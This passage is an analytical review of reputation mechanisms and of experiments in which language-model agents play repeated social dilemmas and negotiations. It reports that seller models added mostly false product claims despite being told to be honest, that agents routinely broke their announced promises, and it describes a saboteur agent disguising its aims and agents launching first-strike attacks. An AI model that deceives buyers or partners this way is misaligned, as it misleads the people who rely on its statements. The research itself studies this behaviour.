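Supplier C's record matters most when partners change, because other agents then have to punish cheats for what they did to earlier partners. Game theorists call it indirect reciprocity when agents cooperate with those that have cooperated with others.

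The simplest version, called image scoring, uses first-order records, which contain only what each agent did. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) traces it to work by Nowak and Sigmund in 1998. An agent counts as good if it cooperated last time and bad if it defected. Everyone is supposed to cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones.

Geng and colleagues work out when learning agents would keep to this. The chance that a partner sees the record, multiplied by the weight on the next round, must exceed the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. In the pump maker's prisoner's dilemma, the cost is 3 and the benefit is 5, so if the weight is a continuation probability of 0.9, partners must see the record more than two thirds of the time.

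That result assumes that agents always punish bad partners, and a selfish agent wouldn't. Suppose every partner sees the record. If the pump maker's agent sends rejects to a known cheat, it saves 3 points this week. Its own label is now bad, so if there is a next week, its next partner sends it rejects and it loses 5 points. The chance of a next week is 90%, so the expected loss is 4.5 points, and the agent does better by sending sound parts to the cheat. If partners rarely see the record, the agent does better by cheating everyone. Either way, it has no reason to treat good and bad partners differently, so a good label has no value.

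Higher-order records solve this by including whom the agent defected on. The rule for turning a record into a label is known as a social norm:

| Last move | First-order norm | Stern judging | A more lenient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | Good | Bad | Good |
| Defected on a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Defected on a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |

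Under stern judging, the pump maker's agent saves 3 points by punishing a cheat and also keeps its good label. Geng and colleagues find that eight such combinations of norm and strategy, known as the "leading eight", are stable for learners if everyone sees the labels and, in the pump maker's game, the weight on the next round is above 0.6.

These norms need more information. To judge whether the valve maker was right to send rejects to a third firm, an observer has to know whether that firm was bad at the time. That depends on how the third firm had treated its own last partner, and so on through earlier dealings. A marketplace can avoid tracing this history by keeping an up-to-date label for every firm, but then everyone depends on whoever assigns the labels. Language models may not be ready to assign them. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that current models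 tend to be too forgiving as judges of reputation to prevent exploitation in the long run. In the group games it studies, every stable norm that sustains cooperation requires agents to refuse to help if even one member of the group is bad.

### Why learning agents ignored the labels

A good norm makes cooperation possible, but agents still have to learn to use it. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested this with groups of ten Q-learners. The learners met at random 200 times per episode for 10,000 episodes, and a central authority labelled them by stern judging. A learner could see its partner's label before choosing a move in each prisoner's dilemma.

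When the benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, the learners cooperated barely more than they did under a norm that labelled everyone bad. A model in which agents imitate successful neighbours predicts 70% to 75% cooperation under the same conditions. Cooperation reached only about 40% even when the benefit was ten times the cost. In the pump maker's game, the benefit is less than twice the cost.

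According to Anastassacos and colleagues, reputation turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, as repetition does. If everyone else ignores the labels, an agent gains nothing from a good one, so it may as well defect. The learners also have to agree on what the labels mean, because they aren't told that 1 stands for "good" and could equally well cooperate only with partners labelled 0. When some learned one convention and others the opposite, cooperation suffered.

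Two remedies raised cooperation. The first replaced some learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with partners labelled good. When these agents made up 20% of the group, the rest reliably learned to cooperate. The second based part of each learner's reward on how well its rule would do against a copy of itself. Cooperation then reached at most 75%, because this reward didn't settle which label meant what. Together, the two remedies achieved at least 90% cooperation with only 5% fixed agents.

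The problem was much harder when the learners also had to label one another. Even when half the group were fixed agents, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the second remedy raised this to 80%. The agents then mostly settled on first-order labels, although such labels give a selfish agent no reason to punish.

Geng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their simulations, agents that started out always defecting could learn each of the leading eight strategies. Whether Q-learners fail therefore depends on the setting. The remedies also have drawbacks. A marketplace would have to run the fixed agents itself, and firms could refuse to let it change what their agents try to maximise.

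### Language models with changing partners

A language model can read a partner's history, so it doesn't have to learn what a label means by trial and error. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared how well six models cooperated with repeated and changing partners. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

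The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest more with another, who could share the returns or keep them. In a public goods game, three players could contribute to a shared pool. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers chose prices, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense.

The continuation probability was 0.8, and models could see the last three rounds of their partners' histories. With first-order records, they saw only the rounds that their partner had played. With higher-order records, they also saw how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, and the partners before those. These are the average payoffs, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

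| | No mechanism | Same partner every round | New partners, first-order record | New partners, higher-order record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Reputation helped on average, but much less than meeting the same partner again, and in the traveller's dilemma it didn't help at all. Arrangements that changed the game did better still. The average was 0.70 when models could hand their decision to a mediator and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts about payments.

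Tewolde and colleagues had not expected such large differences, because they had proved that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation. If the game is likely enough to continue, then under repetition or higher-order reputation, players can reach in equilibrium any outcome that is better for all of them than an equilibrium of the single-round game. Simple strategies are enough. In the proof for reputation, agents cooperate when both have good reputations, and an agent gets a bad reputation only by failing to cooperate with a partner who has a good one.

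However, the theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Defection by everyone is also an equilibrium, as it was for the Q-learners. The proof for higher-order reputation requires an unlimited history. With three visible rounds, the result is weaker, because cooperation may depend on threats that agents would not want to carry out.

The models' moves suggest that cooperation failed because defection spread through punishment. In public goods and the traveller's dilemma, all models except the two Gemini versions defected at least half the time in the first round with changing partners, before anyone had a record. When a partner had just defected, models then defected 80% to 100% of the time. Even a few early defections could spread this way, because each punishment added another defection to a first-order record. Higher-order records showed who had deserved punishment, but the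 models apparently made little use of this. They even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. The models never mentioned reciprocity in their written reasoning when partners changed, though they sometimes did when partners stayed the same.

Each combination was run only three times, but the advantage of repeated partners over first-order reputation is still fairly convincing, since it appeared in all four games and was well outside the reported margins of error in each. First-order records also did better than higher-order records in all four games, but in the prisoner's dilemma and the traveller's dilemma the difference was within the margins of error. When models in the prisoner's dilemma could see two rounds instead of three, higher-order records did slightly better.

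Results for individual models are even less reliable. With higher-order records in the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.89 points a round when shown two rounds, 1.09 when shown three and 1.80 when shown four. There is no obvious reason why three rounds would be so much worse than two or four.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt for comparison. Reputation worked very well in that game. The models averaged 4.96 points with first-order records and 4.89 with higher-order records, compared with 4.79 with repeated partners and 3.67 with no mechanism. The models could evidently cooperate with strangers when cooperating was the best reply to a cooperator. The researchers did not test the game of chicken.

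### When the marketplace sees only complaints

Agents in these experiments see accurate records, but a real marketplace may have to rely on complaints, which are often wrong. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings from real catalogues and competed for buyers. Even when the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false. The simulator had a record of which claims were true, but the marketplace had only each seller's complaint rate.

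Complaints mislead the marketplace in two ways. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so honest sellers get complaints too. Buyers are also less likely to question the claims of a highly rated seller, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints. The researchers designed this penalty to correct for both problems:

loss of reputation = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ), or zero if the complaint rate is below τ

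Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The allowance τ, about 7.5% in the simulation, covers mistaken complaints. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as a seller with a reputation of zero for the same excess of complaints over τ.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under the new rule, compared with 96% under a beta reputation system and 91% under a strong penalty proportional to complaints. The new rule also best balanced harm to buyers against harm to honest sellers with all four language models tested as sellers. A weakness of the beta system is that a long clean record dilutes new complaints.

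The penalty protected buyers mainly by cutting the sales of dishonest sellers. The penalty alone barely changed how often the models lied. They became more honest only when a program also reminded them, after each fall in reputation, to reconsider what might have caused it. When the reminder stayed in place for the rest of the run, false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Explaining in the prompt that false claims hurt reputation and sales was much less effective.

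The reminder runs inside the seller's own agent, which is a problem for the marketplace because a dishonest seller has little reason to install it. The penalty also depends on an assumption about how much less often buyers complain about trusted sellers. The marketplace can't measure this from complaints alone, and Yang and colleagues suggest estimating it with audits in future.

### False reports

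Rivals' invented complaints or friends' invented praise could distort a firm's reputation. One remedy is to weight each report by the witness's credibility. Suppose an honest witness with a credibility of 0.8 says that the valve maker cooperates 70% of the time, and two liars with a credibility of 0.1 each say that it never cooperates. The plain average is 23%, but the weighted average is 56%.

The agent then combines the witnesses' reports with its own experience, giving the reports more weight if it has little experience. But it first needs a record of each witness's accuracy, which it can build only by checking reports against what later happens. Until then, it has to discount honest newcomers as heavily as liars. A witness can also tell the truth many times to become credible and then lie when it matters most.

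In Babashov and Gini's tests against 47 strategies, agents that used witnesses averaged 63.3 points over 25 rounds, compared with 61.4 for agents that relied only on their own experience. The difference was far from statistically significant. Babashov and Gini describe the game as a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection had the worst payoff, which makes it a game of chicken. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about witnesses in either game.

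Another remedy is to ignore complaints up to a certain rate, as Yang and colleagues' penalty does, but a seller can then lie up to that limit. If 30% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied ones complain, a seller could invent about a tenth of its added claims without a penalty. The limit becomes useless if misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones.

### Collusion

Witness credibility gives less protection against two firms that agree to praise each other. If they report 98 sound swaps that never took place, each gets a beta score of 0.99. Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to future work.

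The marketplace could count each partner only once, however many swaps a pair reports. The two colluders would then score 0.67 each. But the pump maker and the valve maker would also score 0.67 after a year of real swaps with each other, when 52 sound crates would normally earn 0.98. Long relationships provide some of the best evidence about a firm, and this rule would discard most of it.

A fee for each reported swap would preserve that evidence and make invented swaps expensive, but honest firms would pay it too. Counting each partner only once also fails if a firm can register many names and trade with itself.

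### Fresh identities

A firm with a bad record may be able to drop it by registering under a new name. With the beta formula, this resets its score to 0.5, which helps any firm that was below that. Friedman and Resnick show in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first. Under their assumptions, including that participants occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can do much better while names are free.

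In the pump maker's game, one week of dues is enough to deter cheating. Suppose a newcomer has to send sound parts in its first week and receive rejects in return. At a continuation probability of 0.9, an established firm that cheats and then returns under a new name expects a total of 8.5 points, compared with 10 if it stays honest. The dues also reduce an honest newcomer's expected total from 10 to 5. Its first partner gains only 3 points from this, so 2 points are lost each time a firm joins.

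An entry fee would let firms trust newcomers from the start. It would have to exceed 3.3 points to deter cheating, and a fee that high would keep out honest firms that expected to make only two or three swaps. Friedman and Resnick also discuss giving each participant one permanent pseudonym. That removes the need for dues, but an honest firm could not escape a bad record caused by mistakes or false reports.

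For software agents, the marketplace also has to decide whether a name refers to the software or to the firm using it. If it refers to the software, a firm can shed a bad record by installing a new version. If it refers to the firm, the record stays when the firm replaces its agent, so a good score may describe a program the firm no longer uses.

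## Do language-model agents build trust in repeated games?

A firm that builds its purchasing agent on a language model can describe the weekly swap in plain words and let the model choose each crate, instead of writing a rule like tit-for-tat or training the agent for thousands of rounds. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such agents could often tell from a record which partners were reliable. But they didn't always act on these judgments, and some kept cooperating with partners they rated as untrustworthy.

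### How the experiments work

In each round, researchers give the model a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and some account of earlier rounds, and the model returns a move in a format that a program can read. Many researchers also ask the model for a message to the other agents, a private explanation or a trust rating.

Playing doesn't change the model, so the only information an agent has about its partner is what the next prompt contains. Studies differ in what they include. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) gives agents every past move and payoff. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives them only their own past moves and explanations. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) discards the transcript after each negotiation, and an agent carries forward a single trust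 score for each partner.

Researchers have to measure a model's stated trust separately from its moves in the game, because it can state trust without acting on it, or act trustingly without stating it. For example, the pump maker's agent could rate its trust in the valve maker's agent 5 out of 5 and still ship the valve maker rejects.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues; preprint 2023, journal version 2025) is an early point of comparison. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier paper found GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after one bad experience with a partner. This behaviour is close to the grim strategy.

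### Six games with promises

Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play ten rounds. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent privately wrote down the move it planned to make and what it would announce.
2. The agents announced their moves one after another. The announcements were not binding.
3. After reading all the announcements, each agent chose its actual move.
4. Each agent saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated the others from 1 to 5. Its ratings and short notes went into its next planning prompt.

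The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. They played these games:

| Game | Rules | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. | 3 |
| Public goods | Each agent puts 0 to 5 tokens into a pool, which grows by half before the group shares it equally. | 7.5 |
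| Weakest link | Each agent gets three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort (0 to 5). | 5 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | A volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets −5. | 0.8 |
| El Farol bar | Going to the bar pays 10 if at most two agents go and −5 if more do. Staying home pays 0. | 4 |
| Tragedy of the commons | Each agent keeps the 0 to 5 fish it catches, but everyone gets 0 if the total is above 15. | 3 |

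The first three games reward joint effort. The diner's dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma for five players, because ordering the expensive dish earns an agent 3.8 more whatever the others do. The weakest-link game is a kind of stag hunt.

In the last three games, somebody has to give way. With two players, the volunteer's dilemma would have payoffs of T = 1, R = S = 0 and P = −5, which is a game of chicken except that R and S are tied.

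When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke this share of their announcements and gave each other these average ratings:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97%, rating 1.2 | 27%, rating 2.6 | 98%, rating 1.1 |
| Public goods | 26%, rating 2.1 | 20%, rating 3.2 | 88%, rating 1.6 |
| Weakest link | 15%, rating 3.7 | 0%, rating 5.0 | 25%, rating 3.7 |
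| Volunteer's dilemma | 29%, rating 2.2 | 62%, rating 1.7 | 66%, rating 1.7 |
| El Farol bar | 49%, rating 2.8 | 37%, rating 3.5 | 99%, rating 1.1 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74%, rating 2.2 | 54%, rating 2.3 | 10%, rating 4.3 |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Llama agents acted against nearly all their announcements in the bar game but very few in the lake game.

### What the trust ratings measured

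Across the 18 combinations of model and game, agents rated one another lower where they broke more announcements, with a correlation of about −0.87. The ratings were much less closely related to cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, for example, Llama agents announced in almost every round that they would order the expensive dish, then cooperated by ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99, about as much as the group could earn, but rated one another 1.1. On the scale in the prompt, 1 meant that an agent "will definitely defect/lie", so the agents may have been rating the lie and ignoring the cooperation.

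Shi and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in groups that mixed GPT and Claude agents. At first, these agents usually promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were honestly announcing that they would order the expensive dish. Their ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, although everyone kept defecting and earning 2 a round.

The ratings did not mean the same thing for every model. In the public goods game, GPT and Claude agents both broke nearly all their promises at first and were almost completely honest by the end. But the payoffs imply that GPT agents were then contributing about 0.1 tokens each and Claude agents about 2.1. GPT agents still gave each other low ratings, while ratings among Claude agents rose from 1.0 to 4.2. A firm that read only the ratings could not tell whether a score of 4 meant that a partner would send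 sound parts or that it would tell the firm when it was sending rejects.

The Claude groups also partly recovered from a bad start. In the first round, every agent promised a contribution and then contributed nothing. This would have ended cooperation for good if the agents had behaved as Akata and colleagues' GPT-4 reportedly did. Instead, contributions rose in most of the later rounds, though they were still less than half of what the agents could have given.

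In the weakest-link game, Claude agents announced maximum effort and delivered it in all 1,000 decisions. GPT agents also gave fairly high ratings but averaged only 0.6 of a possible 5 points. They mostly kept their word, so they had apparently promised very little effort.

### When somebody has to give way

The groups did much worse when the agents needed to take different roles:

| Average payoff per round | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | Best possible |
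|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | −0.73 | −1.39 | −0.38 | 0.8 |
| El Farol bar | −0.88 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 1.12 | 1.15 | 2.05 | 3 |

The agents could have earned 0.8 a round in the volunteer's dilemma by taking turns, with each volunteering twice in ten rounds. Without any coordination, they could have earned 0 by all volunteering every round or by each volunteering at random 36% of the time. All three models averaged less than 0. Claude's average means that nobody volunteered in at least 28% of rounds.

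A believable promise to volunteer can backfire because it gives everyone else a reason not to volunteer. In the first round, 98% of agents in the Llama groups and 60% in the Claude groups announced that they would volunteer. None volunteered, so every agent lost 5 points.

At the bar, Llama agents made the opposite mistake. They almost always announced that they would go, and then stayed home. Judging by the payoffs, they went in only one of 1,000 decisions. In terms of the game of chicken, the agents threatened to hold out but then yielded, so they avoided every crash but gave up nearly all the prize.

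An agent in these games can break its announcement without acting in bad faith. For example, an agent that plans to volunteer, says so and then hears two others volunteer does better by changing its mind. GPT agents honestly announced their plan and then switched in 28% to 34% of decisions in the three games where somebody had to give way, and in less than 4% in the other three games.

In the diner's dilemma, Shi and colleagues find that the models that broke their word most often had already written the deviation into their private plan in over 90% of cases. They caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model actually chooses its move.

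### Who loses in a mixed group

A purchasing agent will often face agents from other developers. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents had an average payoff of 0.82 a round, while each GPT agent averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

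Shi and colleagues think that Llama agents treat announcements as commitments and respond to them, while GPT and Claude agents treat them as cheap talk. The payoffs imply that the GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive dish every time, as they did among copies of themselves. Llama ordered the cheap dish in about a third of rounds with GPT and half of rounds with Claude. These payoffs also fit a simpler explanation. Llama agents nearly always order the cheap dish among themselves, so the lone agent might have lost money even if nobody had announced anything.

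The researchers also counted how often an agent's move matched what others had announced. In the groups with one Llama and four Claude agents, where the payoff gap was largest, the Claude agents' moves matched Llama's announcements more often than Llama's moves matched theirs.

Adding a second Llama agent apparently reversed the result. In groups of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the reported averages are 4.38 for Llama and 1.53 for GPT. If those figures are right, the GPT agents must have ordered the cheap dish about nine times in ten, although they never did so with a single Llama agent. Shi and colleagues don't discuss the reversal. Until somebody explains it, the finding that GPT exploits Llama applies only to groups with one Llama agent.

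In the El Farol bar game, one Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged between 7.4 and 8.6 points, while the Llama agents averaged almost nothing. Shi and colleagues describe the differences in this game as minimal, but the largest difference in their full results is in this game. The Llama agents announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, so the Claude agent collected the prize. If it had believed their announcements, it would have stayed home too. It didn't take these points from the Llama agents, since an agent that stays home gets 0 whoever goes.

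### Knowing whom to trust without reaching agreement

Sarker and colleagues gave their agents explicit trust scores and tested whether the scores helped. Five parties negotiated over a project such as a drone delivery service. A deal had to settle five issues with four options each, and it passed if four of the five parties accepted it. Every party had private preferences and a minimum it would accept. One party's secret goal was for no deal to pass, and it had to disguise this as ordinary bargaining.

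The same parties met in 20 negotiations, each of up to 15 rounds. After each one, agents updated their trust in one of three ways:

- **Beta scores.** The model counted good and bad behaviour by each partner, and a program turned the counts into a score with the beta formula, giving older evidence less weight.
- **Rubric scores.** The model scored each partner on five set measures, such as how often its rejection had sunk a deal and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.
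- **Free judgment.** The model chose its own criteria.

With the rubric and free judgment, the new score was 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest assessment. An agent that started at 0.5 and assessed a partner at 0.1 would lower its trust to 0.38.

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning switched on. In their main setting, agents scored the saboteur lowest of their four partners in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation, compared with the 25% expected from random scoring.

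| Share of all assessments that identified the saboteur | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Beta scores | 90–95% | 90–95% |
| Rubric scores | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Free judgment | 98% | 75–89% |

The beta scores were never the best for either model, but they were the most dependable. They could be a reasonable choice for a firm that doesn't know how well its model judges partners, because the model only has to report evidence and the program calculates the scores from it.

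Yet showing agents their trust scores, without advice on how to use them, did not lead to a statistically significant increase in agreements compared with showing no scores. Agents that saw their scores failed to agree in roughly half of the negotiations or more, although every negotiation had deals that suited all four honest parties.

In a typical failure, an honest party proposed a deal that was good enough for every honest party, but the deal fell one vote short because the saboteur and one hard bargainer voted against it. The researchers had instructed the hard bargainer to hold out for better terms. In the main setting, about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores included such a near miss, as did up to 48% of Grok's.

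The voting rule allowed one rejection, and the saboteur was certain to use it, so every honest party had a veto. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome. Its position was much like the game of chicken, where holding out works if the others make a better offer and ends badly if time runs out.

Agents used their trust scores when they voted, but often for the wrong purpose. They were less willing to accept an offer from a proposer they distrusted, even if it was above their minimum. The terms of a deal in this game were fixed once it passed, so an offer was worth the same whoever made it. The scores were more useful for predicting which votes were already lost.

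### Measuring the gap

Sarker and colleagues define the "trust-agreement gap" as the difference between how often agents agree and how often the same model could agree given the same trust scores and the best possible instructions. Nobody can test every instruction, but any instruction that raises the agreement rate shows that the gap is at least as large as the increase.

They took the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents with advice on using trust in proposals and votes. This raised agreement in both settings:

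| How Grok formed its trust | One hard bargainer: scores only | One hard bargainer: same scores with advice | Two hard bargainers: scores only | Two hard bargainers: same scores with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta scores | 35.5% | 66.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |
| Rubric scores | 37.0% | 65.0% | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| Free judgment | 45.0% | 61.5% | 46.5% | 50.0% |

The gains are statistically clear only when there is one hard bargainer. With two, the increases of 3.5 to 8 points could be due to chance. Gemini agents that had advice throughout showed no significant difference from those that never had it. Different advice might still have helped, so this doesn't show that Gemini used its trust well. When a Gemini agent cast the vote that blocked a deal, it ignored or overrode its trust in 74% to 94% of cases.

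Part of Grok's gain may come from the advice. With one hard bargainer, Grok agents with no trust scores agreed in 45.5% of negotiations, and those given the advice but a meaningless score of 0.5 for every partner agreed in 49%. The increase from 49% to 66%, which is still large, is therefore a better estimate of what the beta scores added than the full 30.5 points.

The advice led Grok's hard bargainers to argue more often, when they settled, that the saboteur would keep blocking and that waiting therefore risked getting no deal. A trust score made a difference once an agent connected it to the current vote.

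Agents that agree more often don't always get better outcomes. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of negotiations, but in 67.8% at least one party accepted less than it would have got by walking away.

### Fear of being attacked first

In each period, Chupilkin's agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the agents could not play tit-for-tat because there was no later period in which to retaliate.

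Each of four models played 20 games under each condition. The basic version had two agents that didn't know how many periods there would be. The other conditions added a third agent, told two agents that there were exactly ten periods, or let two agents send public messages. All games stopped after ten periods if nobody attacked. Chupilkin's figures imply that this share of games ended in an attack:

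| | Basic game | Three agents | Ten known periods | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, when the agents had no record to go on and were acting on what they expected from a stranger. GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was that it "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Peaceful agents argued that many periods of peace could be worth more than one successful attack.

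Either argument can be right, because Chupilkin gave the agents only the order of the payoffs. With the pump maker's numbers and a 90% chance of another period, the totals would be:

| | Other agent stays peaceful | Other agent attacks now |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing, prisoner's dilemma payoffs** | 10 | −4 |
| **Attack, prisoner's dilemma payoffs** | 4 | −1 |
| **Do nothing, chicken payoffs** | 10 | −1 |
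| **Attack, chicken payoffs** | 4 | −4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma version, doing nothing is better if the chance that the other agent is peaceful is above one third. Adding a third agent raises that threshold to about 58% for each of the others, if the payoffs stay the same and both have to be peaceful. In the ordinary weekly swaps, tit-for-tat requires a chance of only one sixth.

With chicken payoffs, doing nothing is better than attacking, whatever the other agent does. An agent that fears an attack has no reason to attack first, because a clash would leave it worse off than being attacked. If the game were likely to last fewer than four periods, attacking a peaceful agent would again be the better choice, but an agent that feared an attack would still do better to hold back. The fear that GPT-5 described is therefore a reason to attack only if being caught unprepared is worse than fighting.

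Chupilkin concludes that messages reduced conflict by enabling signalling and reciprocity, but the timing makes this doubtful. Agents chose their first move and wrote their first message at the same time, and could read each other's messages only from the second period on. Yet first-period attacks fell from 51 to 33 with messaging, a drop that nothing a partner had written could have caused. Perhaps the prospect of talking was enough, or perhaps the mention of a public channel made the prompt sound more cooperative.

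### Wording, familiar games and short records

If a sentence about messages in the prompt can prevent attacks before any agent reads a message, other details of the prompt may also affect how agents play. Chupilkin named one of the moves "attack". Shi and colleagues asked agents what they planned to do and, separately, what they planned to announce, which may have suggested to the agents that the two could differ. Researchers can test such effects only by changing the wording and running the game again.

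Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese, with neutral names for the moves. They also multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1 or 10, which leaves the best replies unchanged. They report that cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs and that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. But Option A is defection in their text and cooperation in their main payoff table, so it is hard to be sure whether their reported cooperation rates measure cooperation or defection.

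Language models have also been trained on text about many of these games. When Chupilkin told agents that there were exactly ten periods, Gemini wrote that it would "use backward induction" and worked back from the last period to the first. All 80 games ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first period. Kreps and colleagues had shown that a little doubt about a partner can make early cooperation sensible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though their players could continue after a defection. The agents may have been judging their partner or repeating a textbook answer. A test could present the same payoffs in an unfamiliar story, such as two firms swapping crates.

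None of these experiments has the same models play both a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated two-player game of chicken under otherwise identical conditions. Shi and colleagues come closest, but their games differ in more than the order of the payoffs. A cleaner comparison would change only which outcome is worst, and use payoffs that make taking turns better than mutual cooperation. It would show whether agents that trust each other in the prisoner's dilemma also learn to take turns in chicken.

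Most of the records were also short. Shi and colleagues' agents had ten rounds to judge four partners, and Chupilkin's usually had none. Sarker and colleagues' agents met 20 times, but their saboteur opposed agreement in every negotiation, so the agents never had to detect a partner that behaves well for months before it cheats.
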